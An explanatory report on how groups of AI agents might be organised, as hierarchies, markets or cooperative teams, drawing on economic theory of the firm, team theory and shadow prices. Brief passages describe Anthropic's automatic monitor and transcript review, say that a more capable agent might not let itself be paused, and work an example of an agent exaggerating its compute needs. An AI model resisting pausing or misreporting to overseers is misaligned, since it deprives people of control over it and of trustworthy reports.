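# Hierarchies and cooperative communities of advanced artificial agents

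## What are hierarchies and cooperative communities of artificial agents?

Hierarchies and cooperative communities are two ways of organising artificial agents, which are computer programs that pursue tasks by acting on their own. In a hierarchy, some agents have the authority to assign tasks to others and overrule them. In a cooperative community, agents coordinate through agreement, shared norms or shared goals, and none has the right to command the rest. A market differs from both because agents with separate holdings exchange at prices, meaning that one agent gives something on condition that it gets something back.

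Economists have long compared hierarchies and cooperative communities among people and firms, and computer scientists have compared them among programs. The comparison matters more in practice now that companies run large numbers of agents. It also bears on the more speculative question of how agents far more capable than today's would organize their dealings with one another and with people.

### What counts as an agent

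*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) repeats the textbook definition of an agent: any system that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Even a thermostat meets this definition. Older research on groups of agents required more, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists its four requirements: autonomy (the agent controls its own actions and internal state without direct intervention), reactivity (it responds in time to changes around it), pro-activeness (it takes the initiative towards a goal) and social ability (it can interact with other agents in some language).

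Most present-day agents have a large language model at their centre, a neural network that learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model alone turns an input into an output and stops. Zhao and colleagues describe what makes it an agent as a loop. Let *C*ₖ be the context at step *k*, meaning the instructions and results that the model has before it, let *g* be the goal, and let *t* be an outside tool such as a search engine. The agent first takes an action *a*ₖ that produces an output, and then a second operation *a*′ₖ updates the context:

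*y*ₖ₊₁ = *a*ₖ(*C*ₖ, *g*, *t*)

*C*ₖ₊₁ = *a*′ₖ(*C*ₖ, *y*ₖ₊₁, *g*, *t*)

The loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Some systems also carry memories or skills from one task to the next. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually don't change. Two agents that run on the same model therefore differ only in their contexts, goals, tools and stored memories.

Researchers disagree about whether such agents meet the four older requirements. Bădică and colleagues consider them reactive and somewhat pro-active, and see natural language as a powerful medium for social ability. But they also report the criticism that developers often tune models to answer users' requests and don't train them to deal with other agents, so the models can perform poorly when a task depends on what another agent believes or intends. Their autonomy is also doubtful, because so much of their behaviour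 depends on the prompt.

In this report, a society of agents means many artificial agents that act on their own, affect one another and persist beyond a single task. For a sense of current scale, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* took this figure from a statement the company published in September. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If both numbers cover the same agents, each running agent made a decision about every eighty seconds on average.

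These are the company's own figures, and a large number of agents does not necessarily form a society. Thousands of agents that each serve one engineer's request and then stop would hardly affect one another. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes agents that already delegate hours of work to other agents.

### Who decides, who wants what, and who holds what

Discussions of agent societies often conflate three questions. The first is whether decisions come from a single point (a centralised arrangement) or from many agents (a decentralised one). The second is whether the agents' goals coincide. The third is whether agents hold resources separately, so that some computing time, money or data belongs to one agent and not to another.

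Where decisions are made and whether agents share goals can vary independently. A company might put a thousand copies of one agent under a single controller or let them coordinate through a shared notice board. The goal is the same in both cases, but decisions are made in different places. An office worker and a manager may also work in a chain of command while wanting quite different things from life.

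| Arrangement | Who decides? | Do goals coincide? | Separate holdings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Agents higher up; in the strict form, one at the top | Not necessarily | Not necessarily; those above can allocate resources |
| Market | Each agent, over what it holds | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Cooperative community | The agents jointly, or each within shared norms | At least in part | Possible but not required |
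| Federation | Each group over its own affairs, a common body over the rest | In part | Yes, apart from what the groups pool |
| Team with a rotating leader | One agent at a time | Largely | Usually not |

An observer thus cannot identify the arrangement from a shared goal alone, or from the absence of a boss alone. Markets and cooperative communities are both decentralised, but a market requires separate holdings, whereas a community of agents with one goal might have no use for property.

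Hierarchies differ in where decisions are made. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes the standard hierarchy as a tree, in which data travel upwards and control flows downwards. In what it calls a simple hierarchy, the agent at the top makes the decisions. A uniform hierarchy leaves each decision to an agent that has both the information and the authority to make it, and passes matters upwards only when necessary. In a multi-divisional hierarchy, each division has complete control over its own product, while a higher body evaluates the division's performance and offers guidance but stays out of its decisions. Both strict and loose forms have an established relation of authority, or "who guides whom" in the words of *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), so an agent that sees more than the others but can only advise them is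 not their superior.

Procedures can also mislead. The contract net, a method from around 1980 that Horling and Lesser describe, resembles a market because agents bid for work. An agent with a task too large for it splits the task and announces the parts to some of its peers. Willing peers send bids, which contain information about the bidder but need not include a price. The announcing agent picks a winner, which may then split its own part and announce again. Repeating this produces a tree of contractors and subcontractors with most features of a hierarchy, although no agent had to bid or own anything. The method is also short-sighted, because a contractor may take the one bidder that another contractor needs.

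Mixed forms of this kind are common. Horling and Lesser distinguish nine types of organisation, report general agreement that no single type suits every situation, and note that some situations need several at once. One of the nine is the holarchy, made up of nested groups that each answer to a larger group but decide how to carry out their own tasks. Among language-model systems, Bădică and colleagues identify a hybrid type in which agents collaborate freely within a team while a central controller coordinates the whole. A team with a rotating leader is mixed in a different way, because each leader can command the others, but only until the next agent takes over.

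Two further terms describe the world as a whole. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, and a multipolar world has several independent powers, none able to command the others. Neither term specifies how agents are organized within or under each power. A singleton could be a council of equals that leaves most production to markets, and a multipolar world could consist of five rigid hierarchies.

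### Shared goals and separate goals

Decades ago, computer scientists distinguished distributed problem solving from other work on multiple agents. Durfee's *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* describes it as the effort to get agents to work together well on problems that require collective effort. Suppose ten roadside sensors each see one stretch of motorway and must together track a lorry. No sensor can do it alone, and none has any reason to mislead the others. For Durfee, solving such problems well takes coherence (the agents want to work together) and competence (they know how to). Research on distributed problem solving largely assumes coherence and studies competence.

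Multi-agent systems in the narrow sense, by contrast, have agents that may come from different designers and pursue different goals, so getting them to act coherently is itself a problem. Durfee and Rosenschein observed in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* that people already applied the term to any system of interacting agents, from human beings down to simple rules, and people still use it that broadly today.

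Agents can act coherently without having identical goals. A designer can give them all the same goal, or can leave them self-interested and either reward each one only for the joint result or penalise those that do not cooperate. The behaviour may look the same from outside, but the difference would show if the payoffs or penalties changed.

Under the old division, many of today's language-model systems count as distributed problem solving. A controller splits up one user's task, hands the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Bădică and colleagues agree with critics that many systems sold as multi-agent are really distributed applications of a language model. This limits what experiments on them can show. A trial in which every agent works on the same task can measure competence and compare how well different structures perform. It shows much less about whether agents with separate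 interests would keep cooperating, because the experimenters gave all the agents a shared goal from the start.

### How artificial agents differ from people

Economists and game theorists developed their theories mainly to explain how people and firms behave. Some of their conclusions depend on facts about people that are not true of software, most obviously that nobody can duplicate a skilled worker overnight.

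Anyone who controls the files of a present-day agent can copy it almost without restriction. An operator can start a fresh agent from the same weights, or duplicate a running one along with everything in its context. Each copy needs its own computing time. The idea of cloning agents predates language models. Horling and Lesser describe a method from 1998 in which an overloaded agent calculates the best moment to clone itself, finds an idle machine to run the clone, and hands over some of its tasks. If the clone remains subordinate to the original, the two form a small hierarchy.

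An operator can also pause an agent today by storing its context between two steps of the loop and resuming from it later, although the outside world may have changed in the meantime. According to Mint, every action by Anthropic's agents passes through an automatic monitor before it takes effect, usually within seconds, which amounts to a brief pause. Zhao and colleagues treat approval and interruption as constraints that the agent cannot bypass. This is a rule for designers and does not guarantee that a much more capable agent would let itself be paused.

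Agents can be merged only partly. One agent can read another's notes, and several can write to a common memory, but two agents cannot simply pool what each has learned. Bădică and colleagues explain why with an example. If a user tells a language model that Costin Bădică is the new head of Google, the model can use the claim for the rest of that session, but not in the next user's session. To change the model itself, developers have to retrain it, which is expensive. In the older cloning systems, an operator could merge or delete clones once their overhead outweighed their contribution, but those agents were far simpler. Copies of a language-model agent mostly exchange text, and a summary can leave out details that later prove important.

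Inspection is partial for a different reason. Overseers can observe agents' behaviour on a scale that no human workplace approaches, but the reasons behind it are much harder to discover. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions it screened in August 2026, and according to Mint a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. The expert systems of the 1980s stored explicit rules that an engineer could trace, whereas a language model's knowledge is spread across billions of weights, and Bădică and colleagues call it a black box. An overseer can therefore read nearly everything an agent did and still be unsure what it would do in a new situation.

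Agents in the same system can also run at very different speeds, because a smaller model or faster hardware shortens each step. But a language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the last, so extra chips cannot shorten a single agent's work indefinitely. If subordinates run much faster than their supervisor, it must either slow them down or let many decisions go unchecked.

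### Where one agent ends

Because agents can be copied, it is unclear how to count them. In a centralised system, an orchestrator is the agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Suppose it assigns work to thirty agents running on the same weights as itself. Counting by weights gives one agent at work in thirty-one places, while counting by contexts gives thirty-one agents in a hierarchy. The case for a single agent is stronger if they all write to one lasting memory and weaker if each keeps a private memory. Anthropic's 30,000 is presumably a count of running agents, and the number of distinct models would be far lower.

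Agents with identical weights can have different goals. In one common design that Bădică and colleagues describe, an agent writes a plan and a critic looks for flaws in it. Both may run on the same model, but their instructions give them opposing goals. Agents running on different models can also work toward the same goal. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who learned their trade in different places.

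The idea of a holarchy suggests that a group of agents can be treated as one agent or as many, depending on the purpose. The term comes from the writer Arthur Koestler, who coined "holon" for a unit that is both a whole in itself and part of something larger. A customer who sends a request to the orchestrator deals with a single supplier, while an engineer investigating a wrong answer has thirty-one records to read. For questions of command, trade and agreement, the most useful unit is usually the single run with its own context, because each run has its own instructions, information and access rights. This unit fits least well when copies give up their own continuation for the group, as in what some writers call a superorganism. The group may then be the better candidate for the agent, with its members more like organs.

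## Why do people use both command and exchange, and do the reasons hold for artificial agents?

Human economies use exchange between firms and command inside them. A car maker buys steel from another firm, but a welder usually moves between assembly lines because a manager told him to. Economists have proposed several reasons for this mixture, but those that hold for a factory may not hold for ten thousand copies of one program. No economy of highly capable artificial agents exists to observe, so the evidence here comes from economic theory and the history of human firms.

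### The cost of using a market

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why anyone gives orders if prices coordinate production as well as economists claimed. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, under which a worker agrees, in return for pay, to follow later directions within stated limits. This suits long arrangements, because an employer often cannot know months ahead which of several tasks will need doing, and the worker may not mind which one it is.

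Coase also had to explain why one giant firm does not produce everything. As a firm grows, he argued, each further transaction may cost more to organise, and the person in charge may make worse use of the firm's resources. Some people also prefer small firms, so a large one has to pay them more. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

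New technology can shift that point in either direction. Coase expected the telephone to enlarge firms by making distant work easier to organise, but added in a footnote that it would shrink them if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising work within firms. Artificial agents could also reduce both costs, so their effect is similarly uncertain.

On the market side, Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect agents to make trade much easier by researching products and checking prices for their owners. Other economists have speculated about a "Coasean singularity", in which bargaining becomes so easy that self-interested parties can tailor an agreement to almost any situation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports this idea and an obstacle to it. Operators can start and end agents at will, so an agent may have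 no lasting reputation to lose, and its promises may be cheap talk (words that bind nobody). *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that cheaper purchasing does not settle who must take responsibility for a result when one party did the work, another coordinated it and a third used it.

Exchange has overhead even when all the agents belong to one owner. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies Coase's question to the inside of an AI system and asks why components should not all compete for resources in an internal market. Each round of competition takes computation to signal demand, evaluate performance and update the allocation. With too many components, this overhead outweighs the value of the information that competition provides.

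Command also becomes cheaper, because an operator can start a new agent without recruiting anyone and can change its instructions without renegotiating a contract. None of these works measures whether the cost of command or the cost of exchange is falling faster, so Coase's theory cannot yet predict whether artificial agents would lead to larger firms or to more trade.

### Knowledge that nobody holds in one place

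Coase treated the limits of management as a cost that rises as a firm grows. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave a reason for those limits. Experts might pool scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns the circumstances of a particular time and place. One person knows of an idle machine, and another earns a living by filling half-empty cargo ships. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions that depend on it.

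That person, however, knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's solution was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. The price rises in either case, and buyers all over the world use less tin without knowing which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise as well. Each buyer needs to watch only a few prices.

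Hayek accepted that even a single mind with all the data would need numbers that work like prices to decide where a scarce resource does most good. Economists call these numbers shadow prices when a planner computes them without any sale. Agents that need to measure scarcity therefore do not necessarily need to trade. Hayek's case for markets depends on the claim that no single mind can have all the data.

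### Ownership and effort

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a third explanation, the property-rights theory of the firm, in papers from 1986 and 1990. No contract covers every situation, and whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it in the cases the contract leaves open. This affects how much effort people put in beforehand.

Suppose a café manager could spend months learning her neighbourhood's tastes. If a franchise company owns the café and the two sides later fall out, she has no oven and her knowledge earns her little. Because she expects this, she learns less. Economists call this danger hold-up, meaning that once one side has committed itself, the other can insist on better terms. If she owns the café, the same effort raises what she could earn alone, so she can demand a larger share in any bargain. But making her the owner weakens the company's incentive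 to invest in the café, so the theory implies that an asset should belong to the side whose effort matters more.

An artificial agent may not need ownership as a reward for effort. If it fully shares its overseer's goal, it will learn the neighbourhood's tastes whoever owns the café. But designers cannot be sure what an agent is optimising, because they cannot state in advance everything they want. Hadfield and Koh therefore compare specifying an agent's reward to writing an incomplete contract. An agent with different goals might neglect work that nobody can check, and giving it property would help only if it wanted what the property yields. The theory applies most directly to agents that represent separate people or firms, because those owners still decide whether to pay for better data and training.

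### When AI favours central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, combine Hayek's argument with the property-rights theory. Their simplest model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The three first settle who owns the cafés, and then each makes an effort that no contract can specify. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

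The gain from deciding jointly enters as a number λ, which is at least 1: a manager's extra effort produces λ times as much when headquarters directs both cafés together. A second number, α, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the value of her effort a manager could achieve without headquarters. Let *v* be what a little more effort produces when she works with headquarters and her own café only, and let *V* be what it produces when all three parties and both cafés take part. Her reward for that extra effort is then:

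Headquarters owns both cafés: *V*/3 + λ*v*/6

Each manager owns her own café: *V*/3 + *v*/6 + α*v*/2

The last term comes from her fallback, which she loses if she owns nothing. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

λ > 1 + 3α

It also gives headquarters at least as strong an incentive as before, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If a manager could achieve a fifth of the value alone, the condition requires joint direction to make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain in productivity is enough. Central ownership can also produce more below the threshold, for example when headquarters' effort matters most.

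Hayek's obstacle reverses the result. Suppose that each café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot pass on. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager cooperates with it, the two of them can run only one café and lose the gain from joint direction. Headquarters therefore has the same incentive under either form of ownership, while the managers have a stronger incentive as owners. Local ownership is then better, however large λ is.

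AI can weaken this obstacle by turning local knowledge into records that headquarters can hold, such as detailed sales data or transcripts of skilled employees at work. Once the knowledge can move, it can move together with the café, and the first condition applies again. AI can also let headquarters consider more at once. With *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* of their assets, the condition for central ownership becomes

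λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For a hundred cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can process ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can process all hundred. Headquarters also needs only one link to each café. Thomas Malone's cost models compare this saving across structures.

Much depends on the assumption that the managers cannot strike a deal with each other unless headquarters takes part. If they could, the same arithmetic would raise the first threshold to at least (1 + 2α)/(1 − α), which is 4 instead of 2.5 for α = 0.5. Agents that can negotiate with little time or effort would be well placed to make such deals, so AI could strengthen the case for decentralisation in a way that the model leaves out.

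Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge other forces that push towards local control. If headquarters can send its own knowledge to the branches, local control may become feasible where it was not before. Artificial agents ordinarily share knowledge this way, since every copy starts with what the original learned in training. Distance can also require local control, as when a vehicle on Mars has to act on its own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Machines will also meet situations that nobody foresaw, some of them created by other machines, so local agents may need the right to decide.

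The evidence for the model comes from human firms. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasise and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Both companies used computers to move decisions from shops to headquarters, as the model predicts.

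Figures for whole industries are harder to interpret. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. But a large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, and most of this growth came before capable language models. *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites research that points the other way. Brynjolfsson himself, with Lorin Hitt, documented decentralisation driven by information technology, and in a model by Luis Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, cheaper communication makes organisations flatter.

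### Knowledge that only action creates

Critics object that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat knowledge as something that already exists and only needs collecting. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which answers them, gives the Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys consistently suggested that nobody wanted a portable tape player that could not record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979 over the rest of the company's objections, and people came to want it partly because it existed. A planner with perfect data on tastes in 1978 would have missed this demand.

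The example makes a stronger case for experiments than for markets. Morita used his authority as boss to overrule his colleagues and try the idea, and buyers outside the firm determined whether it succeeded. A central AI could also try risky ideas. *AI and the upside-down world*, an essay from the pension investor APG, accepts this but asks who would decide which ideas to test and which failures to abandon. Millions of firms, investors and consumers now make those choices separately. If a single system made all of them, one blind spot could affect every trial, even if many copies of one model shared the work.

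Markets also test judgement through losses. An entrepreneur who invests badly loses his own capital and has less to invest next time, whereas a planner can keep spending other people's. An artificial controller could easily score its projects and close the failing ones, but it would still apply a standard that it or its designers had chosen. Cosmos Institute argues that a reward function cannot evaluate its own weights.

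The Institute's argument from tacit knowledge, or skill that people cannot put into words, is weaker. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but could never list all the cues. But the essay concedes that the philosopher Michael Polanyi once thought much the same about driving, which machines now do well. More capable agents might acquire the bank manager's skill too, though they still would not know the result of an experiment that nobody had run.

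Knowledge might also become dispersed again, this time among the machines. According to a University at Buffalo blog, a planning AI would have to take account of what many other AIs do and think. Copies of an AI that work on separate tasks build up separate contexts, so a controller could face Hayek's problem with its own subordinates, although it could at least read their records.

### An AI with unlimited computing power

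In the dispute over central planning, Ludwig von Mises argued around 1920 that genuine prices for capital goods could not form without private ownership of the means of production. Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. Hayek then argued that the amount of data and the pace of change made this impossible in practice. Lange held in a piece published posthumously in 1967 that computers had made it easy.

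In *Max*, Parson (2020) works out what would remain difficult if computing power were unlimited. He imagines an AI named Max that runs production in an economy where people still choose what to consume, goods are still scarce and separate firms still exist.

In one version, Max tells every firm what inputs it will receive and what it must deliver. The quantities match perfectly, but managers still have discretion and private information, so they can cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat their staff where Max cannot see it. More computing power does not solve this, because managers have their own goals and can hide what they do. The problem persists in a different form if the managers are AIs with interests of their own. Using copies of Max that truly shared its goal would remove the problem, which is one reason why firms made of copies might grow larger than human ones.

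In a second version, Max sets all prices, and firms keep enough of their profits to have a reason to cut costs and improve their products. Max then needs the information about resources, production methods and tastes that markets would otherwise generate. Parson considers data the weakest part of the scheme. He thinks firms' own systems may already record enough about production, but he is less confident about tacit knowledge and about reports from people who could gain by misreporting.

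The version Parson finds most promising leaves buyers and sellers to agree on a price. Max then adds a tax or subsidy for the deal's effects on outsiders, such as pollution, and adjusts prices to remove monopoly profits. Max's computing power would be an advantage here, since no government can assess every transaction separately. But people who know that Max will change the price afterwards might bargain less carefully or try to manipulate the first stage, which would make the information Max relies on less reliable. Max could also encourage small innovations by varying prices slightly and watching the results. It could not work out what to count as human welfare by computation alone.

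Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that schemes like Parson's ignore how property, prices and profit generate information. The objection is strong against a planner that sets quantities, but weaker against Parson's preferred version, which largely keeps all three. So even assuming free computing, the best arrangement he finds is a market with a central corrector.

### Which reasons carry over

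The marks below are judgements about agents that are much more capable than today's and that operators can copy. Two of the marks depend on whether the agents share a goal.

| Human reason | Favours | For artificial agents | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding prices and negotiating contracts is costly | Command | Weakened | Agents can search and bargain cheaply, but this takes computation and their promises may not be credible |
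| Nobody can specify a long job fully in advance | Command | Kept | Designers cannot foresee every case either |
| Joint decisions can produce more than separate ones | Command | Kept | The gain comes from the task, whoever does it, though direct deals between agents might capture part of it |
| A partner can exploit the other side's commitment (hold-up) | Command | Removed if agents share a goal; otherwise kept | Agents with one goal gain nothing by exploiting each other |
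| A manager can attend to only so much | Exchange | Weakened | AI can process more, but large numbers of fast subordinates also produce more to process |
| Local knowledge stays with the person on the spot | Exchange | Weakened | Overseers can record and copy much of it; delays, rare cases and separate contexts remain |
| Some knowledge appears only when someone acts | Exchange | Kept | Greater capability does not reveal the result of an untried experiment, although one owner can run many |
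| Owners have more reason to invest in an asset | Exchange | Removed if agents share a goal; otherwise kept | An agent that wants the joint result needs no private share, but separate owners still do |
| Losses stop people who judge badly | Exchange | Weakened | A controller can close failing projects, but by a standard that it or its designers chose |
| Some people want extra pay to work in a large firm | Exchange | Removed | An operator pays for computing time, whatever the size of the organisation |

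## Would agents with the same goals need to exchange anything?

Agents that fully shared a goal would have little reason to pay one another. They would still need to find out where resources do the most good and move them there, and a number that works like a price can help with both. Mathematical models of teams and a few computer systems from the 1980s support this answer. For agents far more capable than today's, the only sources are essays, and the only experiment is an informal simulation with language models.

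### Three jobs in one sale

When a baker buys flour, it moves from the mill to the bakery. The price gives the baker some idea of how scarce flour is, and the payment gives the miller a reason to grind more. Because a sale moves resources, reveals information and creates incentives at the same time, these three functions are easy to confuse.

Suppose the miller and the baker are copies of one agent and care only about how much bread the town gets. The miller needs no payment to start grinding. But someone still has to deliver the flour, and without some message the miller cannot know whether this bakery or one across town is about to run out. If the miller sends flour and asks for nothing back, it is sharing the flour rather than exchanging it.

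Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams for cases like this. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes their 1972 definition of a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, adds that the members share beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

Differences in information are enough to cause trouble. Suppose two booking offices sell seats on the same hundred-seat plane, but each sees only its own customers and they cannot communicate. Both want to fill the plane without overbooking it. If each office sells at most fifty seats, one may turn people away while the other has seats to spare. Neither office has lied or acted selfishly, and caring more about the goal would not fill the empty seats, but telling the other office about them might.

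According to *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, the centre of a team estimates in advance what its members are likely to observe, then sets rules for which messages each should send and how each should act on what it knows. The members follow these rules because doing so serves their own goal. The remaining problem is that communication is limited and uses resources.

### Dividing twelve units of compute

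A small example shows how a team can use a price without selling anything. Three agents with one shared goal run three jobs and have 12 units of compute (computing time) between them. If the jobs receive *x*, *y* and *z* units, they contribute 3 ln *x*, 2 ln *y* and ln *z* to the goal, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each further unit therefore adds less than the one before. The best division makes the following sum as large as possible:

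3 ln *x* + 2 ln *y* + ln *z*, with *x* + *y* + *z* = 12

A little more compute is worth 3/*x* to the first job, 2/*y* to the second and 1/*z* to the third. If these values differed, moving some compute from the job with the lowest value to the job with the highest would raise the total. At the best division they must therefore all equal one number, λ:

3/*x* = 2/*y* = 1/*z* = λ

This gives *x* = 3/λ, *y* = 2/λ and *z* = 1/λ. Together the jobs use 6/λ units, which must come to 12, so λ is 0.5 and the jobs receive 6, 4 and 2 units. The total is then about 8.84, against 8.32 if each job had received four units.

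The number λ is the shadow price of compute, the rate at which a small increase in compute adds value to the shared goal. A whole thirteenth unit would add 0.48, slightly less than 0.5, because each further increase adds less than the one before.

A planner can calculate all this only if it knows how valuable compute is to every job. Otherwise, it can post a trial price *p* and ask each agent how much compute it would use if *p* were subtracted from the value of its job for every unit used. The agent with the first job maximises 3 ln *x* − *px*, so it requests 3/*p* units. The other two request 2/*p* and 1/*p*. At a price of 1, the three agents request six units in total, which would leave half the compute idle. At 0.25 they request 24, twice what exists. At 0.5 they request 6, 4 and 2, the same division the planner would calculate.

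The planner only has to raise the price when requests exceed 12 and lower it when they fall short. In this example, one correction is enough. The planner multiplies the trial price by total requests and divides by 12, which turns a price of 1 into 0.5.

The price of compute here is just a number that each agent subtracts in its own calculation, as a step in an algorithm. None of the agents owns any compute, and nobody pays for it.

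The procedure relies on honest requests. Suppose the third agent cares only about its own job and behaves as if that job were worth 4 ln *z*. The price settles at 0.75, and the agent gets 5.33 units while the others get 4 and 2.67. The value of its own job rises from 0.69 to 1.67, but the total value of the three jobs falls from 8.84 to 7.79.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied this temptation in organisations whose units report to a head. He showed that a manager who wants the best result for his own unit may gain by sending false information, and derived payments that remove this incentive. One such payment charges each agent the amount by which its presence reduces the value of the others' jobs. Without the third agent, the other two jobs would be worth 9.06 together. If the third agent is honest, they are worth 8.15, so it pays 0.91. If it exaggerates, they are worth only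 6.12, so it pays 2.94. Exaggerating gains it 0.98 in output but adds 2.03 to its charge. The charge deters lying only if the agent values whatever it has to pay with.

Groves also considered two more familiar schemes. In the first, the head pays a wage only for correct decisions, but must then know which decisions were correct. In the second, the head gives everyone a share of the total result, which requires much less information but pays good and bad decisions alike. Agents that truly share the goal need none of these schemes.

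### How few messages a team needs

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, worked out how much is lost when a team communicates only through prices and requests. They asked the reader to imagine an engineer who must run many production units with computers and channels of limited capacity. One computer, the resource manager, knows the supply of a scarce resource. Each of the others knows the conditions at its own unit and makes one local decision, such as which technique to use. Groves and Radner compared four amounts of communication:

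| Messages | What the resource manager knows | What each unit knows | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Supply | Its own conditions | Lowest |
| A price goes out, a request comes back | Supply and all requests | Its own conditions and the supply | Higher |
| Supply figures go out, full reports come back | Supply and all conditions | Its own conditions and the supply | No higher than with prices and requests |
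| Everyone tells everyone everything | Everything | Everything | Highest |

Sending the centre full reports gained nothing over sending it one number per resource. Full communication among everyone did better, but its advantage over the price scheme stayed below a fixed limit however many units there were. The benefit of communicating at all grew at least in proportion to the number of units, so in a large team the price scheme loses close to 0% of that benefit.

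Both results assume that output follows a quadratic formula and that conditions at different units vary independently. Copies of one agent might break the second assumption, since they could misjudge their conditions in the same way. The members used the price as a message, but the best decisions for the team did not maximise profit at any price common to all the units.

Teams can also use methods that owners would hardly accept. In *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, Groves and Hart let each firm in a team calculate its demand from local information and take that amount until nothing is left, so latecomers get nothing. With suitably calculated demands, output per firm still approaches the best that any method could achieve as the number of firms grows. Team members have no reason to race to be early, as firms that cared about their own output would.

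### Early computer systems that bid

Reid Smith's contract net, the bidding method that Horling and Lesser describe, is an early example of a way for a team to divide up work without a price. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, tested it in a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles over a large area. Some machines had plenty of processing power but no sensors, while others had sensors and little processing power.

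A machine that needed sensor data, called a manager, broadcast an announcement with the type of task, who could bid (machines with sensors in a certain area), what a bid should contain and when bidding closed. Each sensor machine waited until just before the deadline and then bid to the nearest manager it had heard from, because communication was easier over a short distance. Its bid gave its position and listed its sensors. The manager chose bidders that together covered the area with a good variety of sensors, and told each one which sensors to use.

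Smith left out prices because he thought a bid needed more than one number, since different tasks require different things. Bids in an earlier system had stated only how much free memory a machine had. His objection identifies a real limit of the compute example, where all units are interchangeable. The value of a sensor depends on which other sensors the manager has already chosen, so the manager needs descriptions of the sensors.

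The roles were temporary. A machine could be manager for one task and contractor for another at the same time. When most machines were busy, an idle one could announce that it was available and wait for a task. A bid was binding, and a machine that won several tasks queued them.

The contract net works less well with selfish contractors, who could bid for every task and carry out only the most profitable ones. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended it with a penalty that a contractor pays for dropping a task, which gives selfish contractors an incentive to keep their commitments. The size of the penalty also helps cooperative contractors decide whether to drop one task for another, because a contractor on its own cannot tell whether the switch would help the whole system.

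Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, went further and proposed real markets inside computers. They argued that trade and prices can combine the local decisions of many parties into behaviour that works well overall. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), proposed scheduling processors by auction and managing storage by negotiation. If nobody will pay to keep a piece of data, the system can reclaim its space, even when two useless pieces refer to each other from computers whose owners do not trust one another.

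Such distrust makes payment useful, because one owner's program has no reason to save space for another's. If all the programs belonged to one owner, the auction could still run, but the owner would be handing out both the money and the compute, so each program's budget would reflect the priority the owner gives it.

### The claim that exchange would disappear

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. In many industries, firms become more efficient as they grow, for instance by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Dai argued that coordination costs limit their growth, and that these costs rise faster than the number of people involved, largely because those people want different things.

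If every worker were an AGI that did what the chief executive intended, nearly all the costs of differing values would disappear. Dai gave the example of a monopolist who doesn't know how much each customer is willing to pay. Customers have a reason to understate the amount, so the monopolist sets one high price and some worthwhile sales never happen. Copies with the same values could ask one another and trust the answers. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run the entire economy.

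Agents with the same goals would still use prices. Dai expected merged monopolies to charge each other what one more unit costs to produce. Suppose a chip costs 10 to make, its maker sells it for 30, and it is worth 20 to a hospital. The hospital does not buy it. If one owner held both the maker and the hospital, the internal price would be 10, the hospital would get the chip, and the owner would gain 10. The internal price is a shadow price, so nobody needs to collect it.

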